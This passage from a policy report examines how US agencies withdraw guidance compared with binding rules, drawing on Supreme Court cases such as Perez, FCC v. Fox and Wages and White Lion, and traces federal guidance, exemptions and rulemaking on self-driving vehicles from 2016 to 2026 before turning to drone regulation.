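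The board returned the case to the judge to decide whether the flight had been reckless, but that hearing never took place. On 16 January 2015 Pirker agreed to pay $1,100 without admitting guilt, partly because a final ruling was still a long way off, according to Thompson Coburn's *FAA settles trail-blazing drone case for $1,100* (2015).

The case left the most contested part of the FAA's drone policy undecided, although it is often described as a test of that policy. The FAA maintained that commercial drone flights needed its approval, however careful the pilot. The board had no reason to rule on that claim because the FAA had charged Pirker with recklessness. A case against a photographer who flew slowly over an empty field for money would have raised the question, because the FAA would have had to point to a binding rule other than the one on reckless flying.

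### Withdrawing guidance and withdrawing a rule

Agencies have not always been as free to reverse guidance as they are now. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit held in the Paralyzed Veterans case that an agency needed notice and comment to make a significant change to a definitive interpretation of its own regulation. For the next 18 years, such interpretations were harder to change than to issue, at least in that circuit.

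*Perez* ended a lower-court requirement that agencies use notice and comment before reversing a settled interpretation of a regulation. The Labor Department had advised in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. After revising its regulations through notice and comment in 2004, it concluded in 2006 that they were not. In 2010, with the regulation unchanged, it withdrew the 2006 letter and returned to its earlier view. It took no public comments on any of these interpretations. An association of mortgage lenders sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the department. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires an agency to use the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue it, so the department could withdraw an interpretive rule without notice and comment because it could issue one that way.

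Repealing a binding rule is much harder, as NHTSA learned in State Farm (1983). In 1977 DOT adopted a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. NHTSA rescinded it in 1981, after a change of president and before the requirement took effect. The agency reasoned that carmakers would mostly install automatic belts, which owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court struck down the repeal because NHTSA had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone and had not adequately explained its doubts about the belts. The department had to start again and in 1984 issued a new version that phased the equipment in.

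The steps compare as follows, leaving aside any extra duties that a statute or the agency's own regulations impose:

| Step | Withdrawing guidance | Withdrawing a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | No requirement | The agency publishes the proposed repeal and its legal authority |
| Public comment | No requirement | The agency takes comments and answers the significant ones |
| White House review | Depends on the president's current orders | OIRA reviews the proposal and the final text if the rule is significant |
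| Explanation | A reasoned one, if a court can review the withdrawal | A reasoned one based on the record, covering obvious alternatives to full repeal |
| Effective date | Can be immediate | Normally at least 30 days after publication, and 60 for major rules |
| Challenge in court | Only if the withdrawal is final action | Usually open to people whom the repeal harms |

Because no step on the guidance side requires outside participation, an agency can withdraw dozens of documents in a single notice.

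Companies that liked a guidance document may be unable to challenge its withdrawal in court. If the document had no legal consequences while it was in force, its withdrawal usually has none either, and a court will dismiss the suit for the same reason it would have dismissed a challenge to the document itself. There are exceptions for guidance that in practice gave people something definite, and the case law on reliance is mostly about these.

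### How far reliance protects companies

The leading case on changes of policy is FCC v. Fox (2009). The FCC had declined to act against broadcasters for a single, non-literal use of an offensive word, and then reversed itself. The Supreme Court upheld the change, holding that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if its new factual findings contradict the earlier ones, or if the old policy has produced "serious reliance interests".

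This protects a company's right to an explanation, but the agency can still drop the old policy. When the case returned in 2012, the Court set aside the FCC's findings against the broadcasters on a different ground, that they had not had fair notice of the stricter policy when the programmes aired. A company that follows guidance is therefore safer from punishment for past conduct than from a change in what it may do next.

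Congress has sometimes written that protection into law. Under the overtime statute in *Perez*, an employer that relied in good faith on the Labor Department's written interpretation is not liable even if the department later withdraws it. The department's 2006 letter could keep protecting employers for work done before 2010. The U.S. Supreme Court cited this kind of safe harbour as one answer to the lenders' complaint of unfairness. Without such a statute, a company has to argue from general principles of fairness, and the outcome is less certain.

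DHS v. Regents (2020) is the strongest example of a court preserving a policy made without notice and comment partly because people had relied on it. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the DACA programme by memorandum, letting certain immigrants who had arrived as children stay and work in the United States. It ended the programme by another memorandum in 2017. The parties agreed that DHS had the power to do so, but the Supreme Court set the decision aside, 5 to 4, because DHS had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, and had not weighed how some 700,000 people had come to rely on DACA.

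DACA was unusual guidance, however, because officials took individual applications, decided them by a standard procedure, and granted benefits such as permission to work. A document that recommends good practice in vehicle design has no applicants and grants no benefits, so Regents probably offers little help to a developer who followed it.

The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to the ordinary case in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). E-cigarette makers needed FDA authorization to keep selling their products. Before the September 2020 application deadline, the agency published guidance and held public meetings on what applications should contain. More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products. The FDA rejected applications from two makers of flavoured liquids because they had not submitted a randomised controlled trial, a long-term study that followed the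 same users, or other strong evidence that their flavours benefited adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. It did not evaluate their marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency", although it had earlier called such plans critical.

The companies argued that the FDA had departed from its guidance on the evidence it required, the comparison with tobacco flavours, the type of device, and the marketing plans. The FDA answered that its guidance was full of qualifications and guaranteed nothing. The Fifth Circuit found this argument outrageous and ruled for the companies in 2024. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously vacated that ruling.

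On the first three points, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the FDA had not changed its position:

- FDA officials had discussed which kinds of study were stronger, without committing the agency to a minimum. They had warned that literature reviews, which both companies relied on, were weaker support.
- The FDA had never told applicants in so many words to compare their flavours with tobacco. The Court still thought the requirement followed naturally from what the agency had published about flavours and young people, and noted that the companies' own applications had attempted such comparisons.
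- In 2020 the FDA had announced that it would concentrate enforcement on flavoured cartridges, which these companies did not sell. It had not promised to leave other products alone. The Court added that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest.

The FDA did not contest the lower court's finding that it had changed its position on marketing plans. It argued that the error was harmless because it had since read similar plans from other companies and rejected them too. The Court sent the question of whether the error was harmless back to the Fifth Circuit with little further instruction, as The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes.

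The U.S. Supreme Court assumed in a footnote that an agency must explain a change from a position it took in non-binding guidance. It did not decide the question, because neither side disputed it, and it had traditionally applied that duty to positions taken in more formal settings. The footnote may matter more to other industries than the result of the case. A future court could hold that an agency owes no explanation for abandoning ordinary guidance, which would leave companies with even less protection than they have now.

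On 19 August 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel sided with other e-cigarette makers, holding that the FDA's repeated denials of flavoured products amounted to a rule that required notice and comment, according to Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA's E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). The court vacated the denials in seven consolidated cases and returned the applications to the agency, according to *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, a post by Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the manufacturers. The Supreme Court had declined to decide the notice-and-comment question in 2025, and other circuits may disagree with the panel.

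Under these rulings, companies cannot hold an agency to vague guidance. But if the guidance is specific enough to rely on, and the agency applies it consistently, a competitor or an advocacy group can argue that it is a binding rule that needed notice and comment. A company that wants enough assurance to build a factory is usually better off asking for an exemption, a waiver or a rule.

### Agency interpretations after Loper Bright

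Guidance also once gained legal force from courts' deference to agencies. Concurring in *Perez*, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the U.S. Supreme Court had made interpretive rules effectively binding. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and under *Auer* (1997) they did much the same for its reading of its own regulations. If a court must accept the agency's reading, Scalia wrote, people have to obey it as they would a binding rule. An agency could even write a vague regulation and fill in the details later through guidance.

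The Supreme Court has since removed most of the force that guidance gained from judicial deference. Kisor v. Wilkie (2019) kept Auer deference but limited it to regulations that remain truly ambiguous after close study, and to readings that reflect the agency's considered official view. Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) overruled Chevron, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

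Loper Bright probably changed less for guidance than for rules. In Christensen v. Harris County (2000), the Court had already refused to give Chevron deference to opinion letters, policy statements and similar documents. Courts still give these documents only as much weight as their reasoning justifies. They give more weight to guidance that has been consistent over time or was issued soon after Congress passed the statute. Guidance that applies a decades-old statute to a new technology and changes with each administration is neither.

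The ruling also makes courts more likely to strike down a rule that rests on a doubtful reading of a statute, so an agency may gain less by codifying its guidance than Cortez supposed. It still gains a good deal on questions of fact or policy. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* treats the e-cigarette decision as a reminder that courts continue to defer to agencies on such questions.

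Pirker's case would probably have the same outcome today. The board deferred to the FAA's reading of its regulation, but it had already found the definition of "aircraft" clear without relying on the agency.

### Guidance and state law

A binding federal rule can displace state law (preemption). Under the vehicle safety statute, when a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. Guidance is not a standard, so this provision does not apply to it, and states have been free to write their own laws on automated driving where there is no federal standard.

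*Advisory Nonpreemption* (Light, 2017) recommends that an agency announce in guidance that it has authority over a subject but will let the states regulate for now, and set a timetable for returning to the question. The statute gives the federal government authority over vehicle design, while states govern drivers through licensing, insurance and injury law. Self-driving cars blur that division, and it was not clear in 2017 whether local conditions such as snow would matter more than uniformity. Light argues that the benefits of experiment outweigh a temporary period of uncertainty. The argument depends heavily on the timetable, and the temporary period has become a long one because NHTSA still has no performance standard for automated driving.

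Guidance may influence preemption indirectly, because courts sometimes give weight to an agency's view of what its rules displace. Light contrasts two Supreme Court cases on car safety. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Court held that a federal standard giving carmakers a choice of restraint systems barred a suit over a missing airbag. In Williamson v. Mazda (2011), it allowed a suit over a seat belt even though the federal standard again offered a choice. The government's position changed between the two cases, and the Court gave it some weight both times.

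In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), however, the Court refused to defer to the FDA's statement, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of a drug label preempted state injury suits. The FDA had given the public no chance to comment on that position and had reversed its long-held view. In each of the car cases, the agency was at least interpreting a binding standard. An agency that has issued only guidance has no rule whose preemptive effect it could describe.

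### Guidance in injury suits

People hurt by a product can sue under state law whether or not the maker followed federal guidance. Under the vehicle safety statute, even complying with a binding federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability, so following guidance cannot either.

In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care. Many states treat an unexcused breach of a safety regulation as negligence in itself. Departing from guidance is not negligence in itself, but judges may admit the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five (2002), a case about a child injured on playground equipment, South Carolina's highest court held that the trial judge should have admitted federal playground guidelines, although the school district had never adopted them.

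Either side in a lawsuit can use guidance as evidence. A developer that addressed every topic in NHTSA's 2017 guidance would want to tell the jury so, and one that skipped a topic would point out that the agency called the guidance entirely voluntary. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In the T.J. Hooper case (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few in the industry had them.

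Withdrawal matters less in negligence cases than it does to regulators. The jury usually considers what was reasonable when the company acted, so guidance in effect when engineers designed a car may still be relevant after the agency cancels it. Defence lawyers would argue that the cancellation shows the advice was poor, and a judge might exclude the document if jurors were likely to mistake it for law. But a company that drops a safety practice as soon as NHTSA withdraws the recommendation may later have to explain why to a jury.

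## Self-driving vehicles: the record of federal guidance since 2016

The courts and the Administrative Procedure Act left NHTSA and DOT almost free to rewrite their guidance on self-driving vehicles, and DOT often published new policy documents. But NHTSA has replaced its technical advice to developers only once, in 2017, and by September 2026 it had finished only one rule adapting its safety standards to self-driving vehicles.

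### The 2016 policy

The *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* applied mainly to vehicles at levels 3 to 5 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A level 3 system drives but needs a person ready to take over. A level 4 system does not need one but works only in certain conditions, and a level 5 system would work wherever a human could drive. NHTSA divided the policy into four parts.

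In the first part, the agency listed 15 safety topics, among them cybersecurity, crash protection and what the vehicle does after a crash. It asked each company to submit an assessment of how its system handled each topic and to share test data so that regulators, the industry and the public could learn from it. A separate assessment covered level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road.

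The second part was a model policy for states, which NHTSA hoped would spare manufacturers from building "50 different versions" of a vehicle. The policy left licensing, registration, traffic law, insurance and liability to the states. In the third part, NHTSA explained how companies could use its existing powers, and promised to answer simple questions of interpretation within 60 days and rule on simple exemption requests within six months.

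The fourth part described powers that Congress might add, including approval of automated vehicles before sale, much as the FAA approves aircraft designs. With that power, which Congress has not granted, NHTSA could have required the safety assessment instead of requesting it.

DOT expected to revise the policy within a year and about once a year after that. It kept roughly to that schedule until January 2021, but the documents it issued after 2017 did not change the safety advice to developers.

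### What NHTSA kept and dropped in 2017

In *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (ADS 2.0), NHTSA kept 12 of the 15 topics and dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, a commentary from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, welcomed the cuts, arguing that registration and certification belonged to the states and that nobody agreed on an ethical framework for these systems. NHTSA also left out level 2 systems and the discussion of new powers.

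In 2017 NHTSA stopped asking companies to send it an assessment and encouraged them to publish one instead, in whatever form they chose. The new guidance was worded more softly throughout, mostly offering topics to consider where the 2016 version had set out practices that companies "should follow".

NHTSA became firmer only towards the states. In 2016 it said the guidance was not meant for states to write into law, and in 2017 it wrote that it "strongly encourages States not to codify this Voluntary Guidance". Codifying the guidance would have made it binding on companies in that state, although NHTSA itself had never adopted a rule. NHTSA also reminded states that its power over safety defects "extends and applies equally" to automated driving.

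The 2016 policy formally lasted a year, but twelve of its topics have now been in federal guidance for ten years. A company that had organised its safety work around the original list of topics had little to change in 2017. The new administration removed the parts that put pressure on companies, as the political argument and Mendelson's argument about lenient guidance would both predict.

### The numbered series after 2017

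DOT's *Preparing for the Future of Transportation* (AV 3.0), from October 2018, extended federal policy to trucks, transit and roads. A year earlier, NHTSA had noted in ADS 2.0 that federal trucking rules required a trained commercial driver behind the wheel at all times, unless the operator had a waiver or exemption. AV 3.0 announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, would interpret its rules to no longer assume that a truck's driver is a human or that a human is on board.

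That change opened the way for driverless trucks without any amendment to the regulations. FMCSA is still writing the amendments. According to Fischer, the truck developer Aurora has a network of 10 routes across the southern states and plans to have about 200 fully driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The industry's investment depends partly on an interpretation of the regulations that DOT adopted without notice and comment, and that a later administration could reverse the same way. If it did, the companies would have a stronger reliance argument than most under FCC v. Fox, but a court would probably only require DOT to explain the reversal more fully.

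*Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies* (AV 4.0) followed in January 2020. DOT and the White House wrote it, and it covers the work of 38 federal departments and agencies. It sets out ten principles, such as technological neutrality, and lists what each agency was doing, but it gives engineers no design advice.

DOT published the *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* on 11 January 2021, nine days before President Biden took office. The plan builds on AV 4.0, according to a summary of the same title on the European research site Connected Automated Driving (2021). Its goals were to promote collaboration and transparency, modernise regulation, and prepare the transportation system for automated vehicles. Because the plan mostly set out work for officials who were about to leave, the next administration had little reason to follow or cancel it.

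Each document after ADS 2.0 covered a different subject, so Skees and Mitchell's comparison of the numbered series to software versions is misleading. In 2021, a developer looking for federal advice on testing or cybersecurity still had to read the 2017 document. The department's policy papers seem to fit the constant revision that Hagemann and colleagues predicted, while NHTSA's technical advice seems closer to the neglect that Cortez feared.

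### ADS 2.0 through two changes of administration

The Biden administration neither cancelled the series nor added to it. NHTSA worked mostly through other instruments in those years, including a crash-reporting order in 2021, a final rule in 2022 and a proposed voluntary programme, AV STEP, in January 2025. When the Trump administration announced its own strategy in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026), it complained of "years of AV policy inaction" under its predecessor. The complaint is fair about guidance but not about rules, since the Biden administration finished the only rule.

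The best evidence that ADS 2.0 stayed in use is a routine notice, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, NHTSA needs periodic permission to keep asking companies for voluntary safety reports, a request that had not changed since 2017. It opened the renewal for comment in October 2024, under President Biden, and published the follow-up notice in February 2025, a month into President Trump's second term.

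The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to have companies say where they would publish crash and mileage data. NHTSA replied that revising the guidance was outside the scope of the renewal. An associate administrator for research signed the notice, so the renewal probably reflects staff continuity more than a decision by either president's appointees to keep the document.

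A fatal accident had not changed the guidance either. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. After investigating, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the voluntary reports mandatory and evaluate them. In 2025 NHTSA replied that the 2017 guidance "upholds a voluntary approach". This counts against the role Cortez gives to outside shocks, although one death may have been too small a shock to test the idea properly.

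NHTSA began to replace ADS 2.0 only in 2026. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, announced new guidance in March, and the agency opened the docket for its draft chapters in July. Because comments stay open for at least a year, the final version is unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027, about ten years after ADS 2.0.

The first topics Fischer lists are emergency responders, safety management systems (a company's internal procedures for finding and controlling risks), remote assistance and post-crash protocols. Of these, only post-crash behaviour had its own heading among the 12 topics in ADS 2.0 in 2017. The new topics reflect how far the industry has moved since then. Robotaxi companies now sell hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so remote assistance and encounters with fire crews are now routine.

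### The 2025 framework and the 2026 strategy

DOT's framework of 24 April 2025 contained little advice for developers, but it mattered for what NHTSA did under its three principles. That day, the agency shortened the crash-reporting order and began offering US-built vehicles the research and demonstration exemptions previously given only to imports. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that limiting the exemptions to imports had unintentionally favoured companies that built their vehicles abroad. From 2016 through 2025, the agency exempted more than 460 imported vehicles for projects in 31 states.

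The national strategy of September 2026, *America Leads* (also called AV 5.0), covers five DOT agencies and expands the three principles into four goals: safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation, and corridors where vehicles can operate across state lines. In it, DOT promises to keep investigating defects and collecting crash reports, amend standards that assume a human driver, and process exemptions faster. DOT also tells road owners that automated vehicles won't depend on "smart" roads, which gives states a reason not to spend money on such roads.

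If the strategy supersedes DOT's earlier policy statements, as Fischer reports, it formally ended AV 3.0, AV 4.0 and the Comprehensive Plan. The truck interpretation presumably still stands, because driverless trucks continue to run and the strategy promises rules for them. But if DOT has retired all of AV 3.0, the trucking industry now relies on an interpretation from a superseded document and has to wait for FMCSA to write it into a rule.

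### Adapting the existing safety standards

Many of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards assume that a vehicle has a driver, a driver's seat and pedals. An ordinary car fitted with automated driving can usually comply, but a vehicle built without a steering wheel or pedals may be unable to pass a test that requires a driver to press the brake pedal.

According to the National Law Review, NHTSA's work on this problem began with a rulemaking that has been on its agenda since 2018. NHTSA asked for comments in May 2019 in an advance notice, *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*. It published its first proposals for these crash-avoidance standards nearly seven years later, in March 2026.

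The standards on crash protection moved faster. NHTSA proposed changes in March 2020, under President Trump, and adopted them in March 2022, under President Biden. Where a vehicle has no manual controls, the agency now treats the left front seat as a passenger seat and requires the same level of protection there. Requirements meant to protect occupants no longer apply to delivery vehicles that carry no people. The changes were probably adopted this quickly, despite the change of party, because they suited companies without lowering protection for passengers.

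Part of the long delay over the other standards came from technical work. A research team translated the tests in 81 standards for vehicles without human drivers and published the results in four volumes between 2020 and December 2025, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* (2025). NHTSA could have amended the simpler standards much sooner, however. The proposals it made in 2026 are mostly short:

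- **Standard 102** makes manufacturers display the gear position to the driver. NHTSA would drop the display for automated vehicles that have no manual controls.
- **Standards 103 and 104** cover windshield defrosting, wiping and washing. The same vehicles would not need to meet them, since no human has to see through the glass in order to drive.
- **Standard 110** calls for a tyre-information label on the "driver's side". NHTSA would put it on the left side, or in another place it approves, where there is no driver's side.
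- **Standard 135** covers the brakes of light vehicles. NHTSA would remove the requirement for hand or foot controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but keep the same stopping distances.

NHTSA published the first two proposals on 16 March, the third on 1 April and the last on 26 June. In September 2026 Fischer still described the work as proposed or ongoing, along with changes to standards on lamps, displays, rear visibility, stability control and occupant protection. NHTSA had announced the first two proposals in September 2025, together with one on lamps.

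These amendments will probably become binding before the next presidential inauguration in January 2029. NHTSA took about 13 months, from May 2025 to June 2026, to finish 14 rules that removed obsolete text from its standards, according to Covington (2026), a law firm's review of the year. The brake proposal is more complicated than those rules but much easier to write than a test of driving skill.

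None of the amendments would set a standard for how well a company's system must drive. NHTSA made this distinction in the brake proposal, describing braking at the right moment as "an independent question" of ADS performance.

### A standard for how well the system drives

NHTSA first asked about such a standard in its advance notice *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (December 2020). The agency acknowledged that its earlier notices had dealt more with the design of vehicles than with the performance of the driving system, and asked how it might define and assess that performance. It left open whether the result would be voluntary guidance, binding standards or something in between.

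The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main trade group, preferred guidance. In its comment, it agreed that any framework should be based on performance, but argued against new standards while the technology was still developing. It expected guidance and exemptions to matter in the near term and perhaps become unnecessary later, which is close to Wu's idea that informal methods should last about as long as the uncertainty does.

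NHTSA told Congress in May 2024 that it was still analysing the comments and considering its next steps. Eno found the project at the same stage in July 2025, more than four and a half years after the notice. A change of administration explains only some of this delay, because the Biden administration had a full term in which to act.

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced a new rulemaking on ADS performance, which it expects to produce one or more safety standards. The agency appears to have started again instead of continuing the 2020 project, since the government's regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists the rulemaking for the first time and under a new number. NHTSA plans to identify the "behavioral competencies", or driving skills, that an automated system must show, and then write an objective and repeatable test for each. In early September NHTSA was still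 preparing the advance notice, which the agenda had scheduled for October 2026.

The hard part of setting a standard is designing the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found no consensus on how to evaluate these systems, five years after NHTSA first asked. A company can prepare its software for any fixed set of manoeuvres, so a vehicle might pass every test and still drive badly in situations the tests leave out. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to SAE to help with this problem. If the partnership runs its full term, it will end in mid-2029, after the next inauguration. NHTSA could propose a standard before then, but it is fairly likely that another president's appointees will decide whether to finish it.

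The agenda also labels the project deregulatory, although it would create the first federal requirements for automated driving. The label matters because a January 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation. NHTSA seems to reason that one national test would relieve companies of a "patchwork of State laws", since a federal standard overrides state standards that differ from it.

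### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving and a parallel regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United States voted in favour, along with China, Japan and European countries. NHTSA had taken comments on the draft earlier in the year and, according to Covington, received more than 60, most of them supportive.

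The global regulation covers much of what a successor to ADS 2.0 might cover. The draft that NHTSA published for comment would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, show that their test methods are sound, submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitor their vehicles once they are on the road.

The regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking. Under the 1998 agreement behind such regulations, a country that votes in favour must put the regulation through its domestic process but need not adopt it. Covington notes that NHTSA welcomed the vote without giving specific plans.

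NHTSA may find the UN approach hard to copy. Much of it depends on an assessor's judgement of a company's procedures and evidence, while an American safety standard needs an objective test. NHTSA could probably include the UN material most easily in the new voluntary guidance. The same requirements would then bind manufacturers in countries that adopt the regulation but remain advice in the United States.

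### Exemptions as a way around unfinished rules

Until NHTSA amends the standards, a company with an unconventional vehicle needs an exemption. The delivery company Nuro received the first exemption for an automated vehicle in 2020, for a small low-speed van that carried no people. General Motors applied in 2022 for a robotaxi without a steering wheel and gave up in 2024 without receiving a decision.

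Zoox had more success in getting exemptions. In August 2025 NHTSA gave it a demonstration exemption, the first for an American-built automated vehicle, which let Zoox operate its vehicles but not charge for rides. In September Zoox applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight safety standards. NHTSA received more than a hundred comments on the application. Disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported it, while labour unions criticised it. NHTSA granted the exemption on 30 July 2026, about ten months after Zoox applied. In 2016 the agency had promised decisions within six months, but only for simple requests.

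The form of the grant may matter as much as the number of vehicles. NHTSA used to attach one set of conditions to an exemption for the life of the vehicles, but found that fixed conditions did not suit software that keeps changing. Under its new approach, the exemption permanently requires the company to operate within a separate "operational authorization", which the agency can revise as the system improves or problems appear. A company might start in a small area at low speed and later apply for wider limits.

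This gives NHTSA some of the flexibility that usually leads agencies to choose guidance, but with enforceable terms. It also gives Zoox definite terms to plan around, although they cover only two years of production and can become stricter. The approach covers one company at a time, and people outside the company have less chance to comment on a revised authorization than on the original application.

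NHTSA also published interim guidance on what an application in this process should contain and asked for comments on it at the end of July 2026. At the same time, it adopted an interim final rule that lets vehicles qualify even if the company built them before its exemption took effect. NHTSA is reviewing an application from Robomart, which makes a low-speed delivery vehicle.

Trucking shows the limits of guidance when a binding rule conflicts with it. AV 3.0 had removed the assumption of a human driver, but FMCSA's rules on warning devices for stopped trucks still required someone to get out and place them on the road. Under the Biden administration, FMCSA refused Aurora's request for an exemption. The company sued, dropped the suit in October 2025, and received a temporary waiver in January 2026 that other operators could also use. FMCSA extended the waiver to 9 July and asked for comments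 on a five-year exemption. A friendlier administration changed the outcome, but it still needed a formal waiver to do so.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could end the dependence on guidance by ordering NHTSA to write rules. The House passed a SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, days before NHTSA released ADS 2.0, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Several members introduced narrower bills in 2025, and the main proposals of 2026 are broader:

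- In the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), Representative Bob Latta revived the old title. The bill would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and let developers remove manual controls.
- The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give NHTSA one year to decide each exemption request and make it review all its safety standards every four years.
- The BUILD America 250 Act, which would renew federal surface transportation programmes, contains safety requirements for automated trucks and lets FMCSA override some state rules. It would keep a human on board automated school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials. A House committee approved it in May 2026.
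- Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would turn the concerns in NHTSA's July 2026 letter to developers into law. Companies would have to run an emergency hotline and keep their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official notice. NHTSA would have two years to write a performance rule, and violators would face civil penalties.

Mullin's bill, introduced within weeks of the letter, is the clearest attempt to codify federal vehicle guidance. NHTSA's own rules have taken years to follow its guidance, but passing a bill also takes much longer than introducing one.

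In a July letter, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also asked Congress for legislation that would create a voluntary pilot programme overriding state laws, end the cap on exempted vehicles, and require safety management systems. The last request is notable from an administration committed to deregulation, because it would make mandatory something that NHTSA plans to cover in voluntary guidance.

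The law funding surface transportation programmes was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and supporters hoped to attach vehicle provisions to its renewal. All four bills were pending at the end of July. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### How far state permits filled the gap

With no federal performance standard, states have decided where driverless cars may operate. California requires permits for testing and for deployment, and its regulators can suspend them. In October 2023 the state's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into the car's path. NHTSA could investigate and seek a recall, but it had not issued a permit that it could suspend.

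More states are moving this way. Texas, which had let companies operate without a state permit, now requires one for fully autonomous vehicles. At the end of 2025, California was revising its rules to require safety cases and reports of system failures, which would replace reports on how often a human took over. The Eno Center for Transportation expected more states and cities to update their rules in 2026 as robotaxis reached them.

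Federal guidance has influenced some of these systems. NHTSA reports that some states setting up permit processes may consider a company's published safety report when deciding whether to grant a permit. Applicants in those states have a practical reason to write the report, although NHTSA calls it voluntary and has urged states not to turn its guidance into law.

Permits are only a partial substitute for a federal standard. Requirements differ from state to state, and few state agencies have the engineers to judge a driving system in depth. States also can't exempt vehicles from federal safety standards, so Zoox needed an exemption from NHTSA. Permits have been most useful for controlling operations, such as where a fleet may drive and whether it may keep operating after a crash. DOT's 2026 strategy did not change this division of authority, though its request to Congress for a pilot programme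 that would preempt state law suggests it would prefer fewer differences between states.

### The instruments and what became of them

The table gives each instrument's formal status and its years in use, counted to December 2026. It follows Fischer on which documents the 2026 strategy superseded, and shows pending measures as the sources last described them, between June and September 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Fate | Years in use |
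|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Automated Vehicles Policy | September 2016 | Replaced by ADS 2.0, which kept 12 of its 15 topics | 1 |
| ADS 2.0 | September 2017 | In force; NHTSA began drafting a successor in July 2026 | 9 |
| AV 3.0 | October 2018 | Replaced by the 2026 strategy | Almost 8 |
| AV 4.0 | January 2020 | Replaced by the 2026 strategy | Under 7 |
| Comprehensive Plan | January 2021 | Replaced by the 2026 strategy | Under 6 |
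| AV Framework | April 2025 | In force; the 2026 strategy builds on it | Under 2 |
| Interim guidance on exemptions | July 2026 | In force while NHTSA considers comments | Under 1 |
| National strategy (AV 5.0) | September 2026 | In force | Under 1 |
| Advance notice on regulatory barriers | May 2019 | No final rule; separate proposals followed in 2026 | None |
| Advance notice on a safety framework | December 2020 | No proposal followed; NHTSA opened a new project in 2026 | None |
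| Occupant protection rule | March 2022 | In force as binding law | Over 4 |
| Proposals on standards 102, 103, 104, 110 and 135 | March to June 2026 | Pending | None |
| ADS performance standard | Announced March 2026 | Advance notice in preparation | None |
| UN global technical regulation | June 2026 | Adopted by the UN body, but not binding in the United States | None |
| Zoox commercial exemption | July 2026 | In force, for two years | Under 1 |

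## Drones: from advisory circulars to binding rules

Drones are the clearest case of binding rules replacing guidance. The FAA also began with voluntary advice but has since written binding rules for most of what people do with small drones. Three are in force: a registration rule (2015), a rule for routine flights within the pilot's sight (2016) and a rule on identifying drones in the air (2021). A fourth, for flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under White House review on 8 December 2026.

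### One page of advice

In the one-page Advisory Circular 91-57, *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981), the FAA asked people who flew model aircraft to choose a site well away from populated areas and to keep spectators away until they had tested the aircraft. It also asked them to stay below 400 feet, tell the airport before flying within three miles of it, and give way to full-size aircraft. Compliance was voluntary, and the FAA remarked that modellers generally showed good judgement already.

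The FAA did not revise the circular for 34 years. It probably lasted because flying model aircraft was a small hobby with its own clubs and safety codes, and nobody had much reason to ask for a change. The circular became a problem only when cheap cameras, batteries and autopilots made the same kind of aircraft useful to businesses.

### The 2005 and 2007 policies

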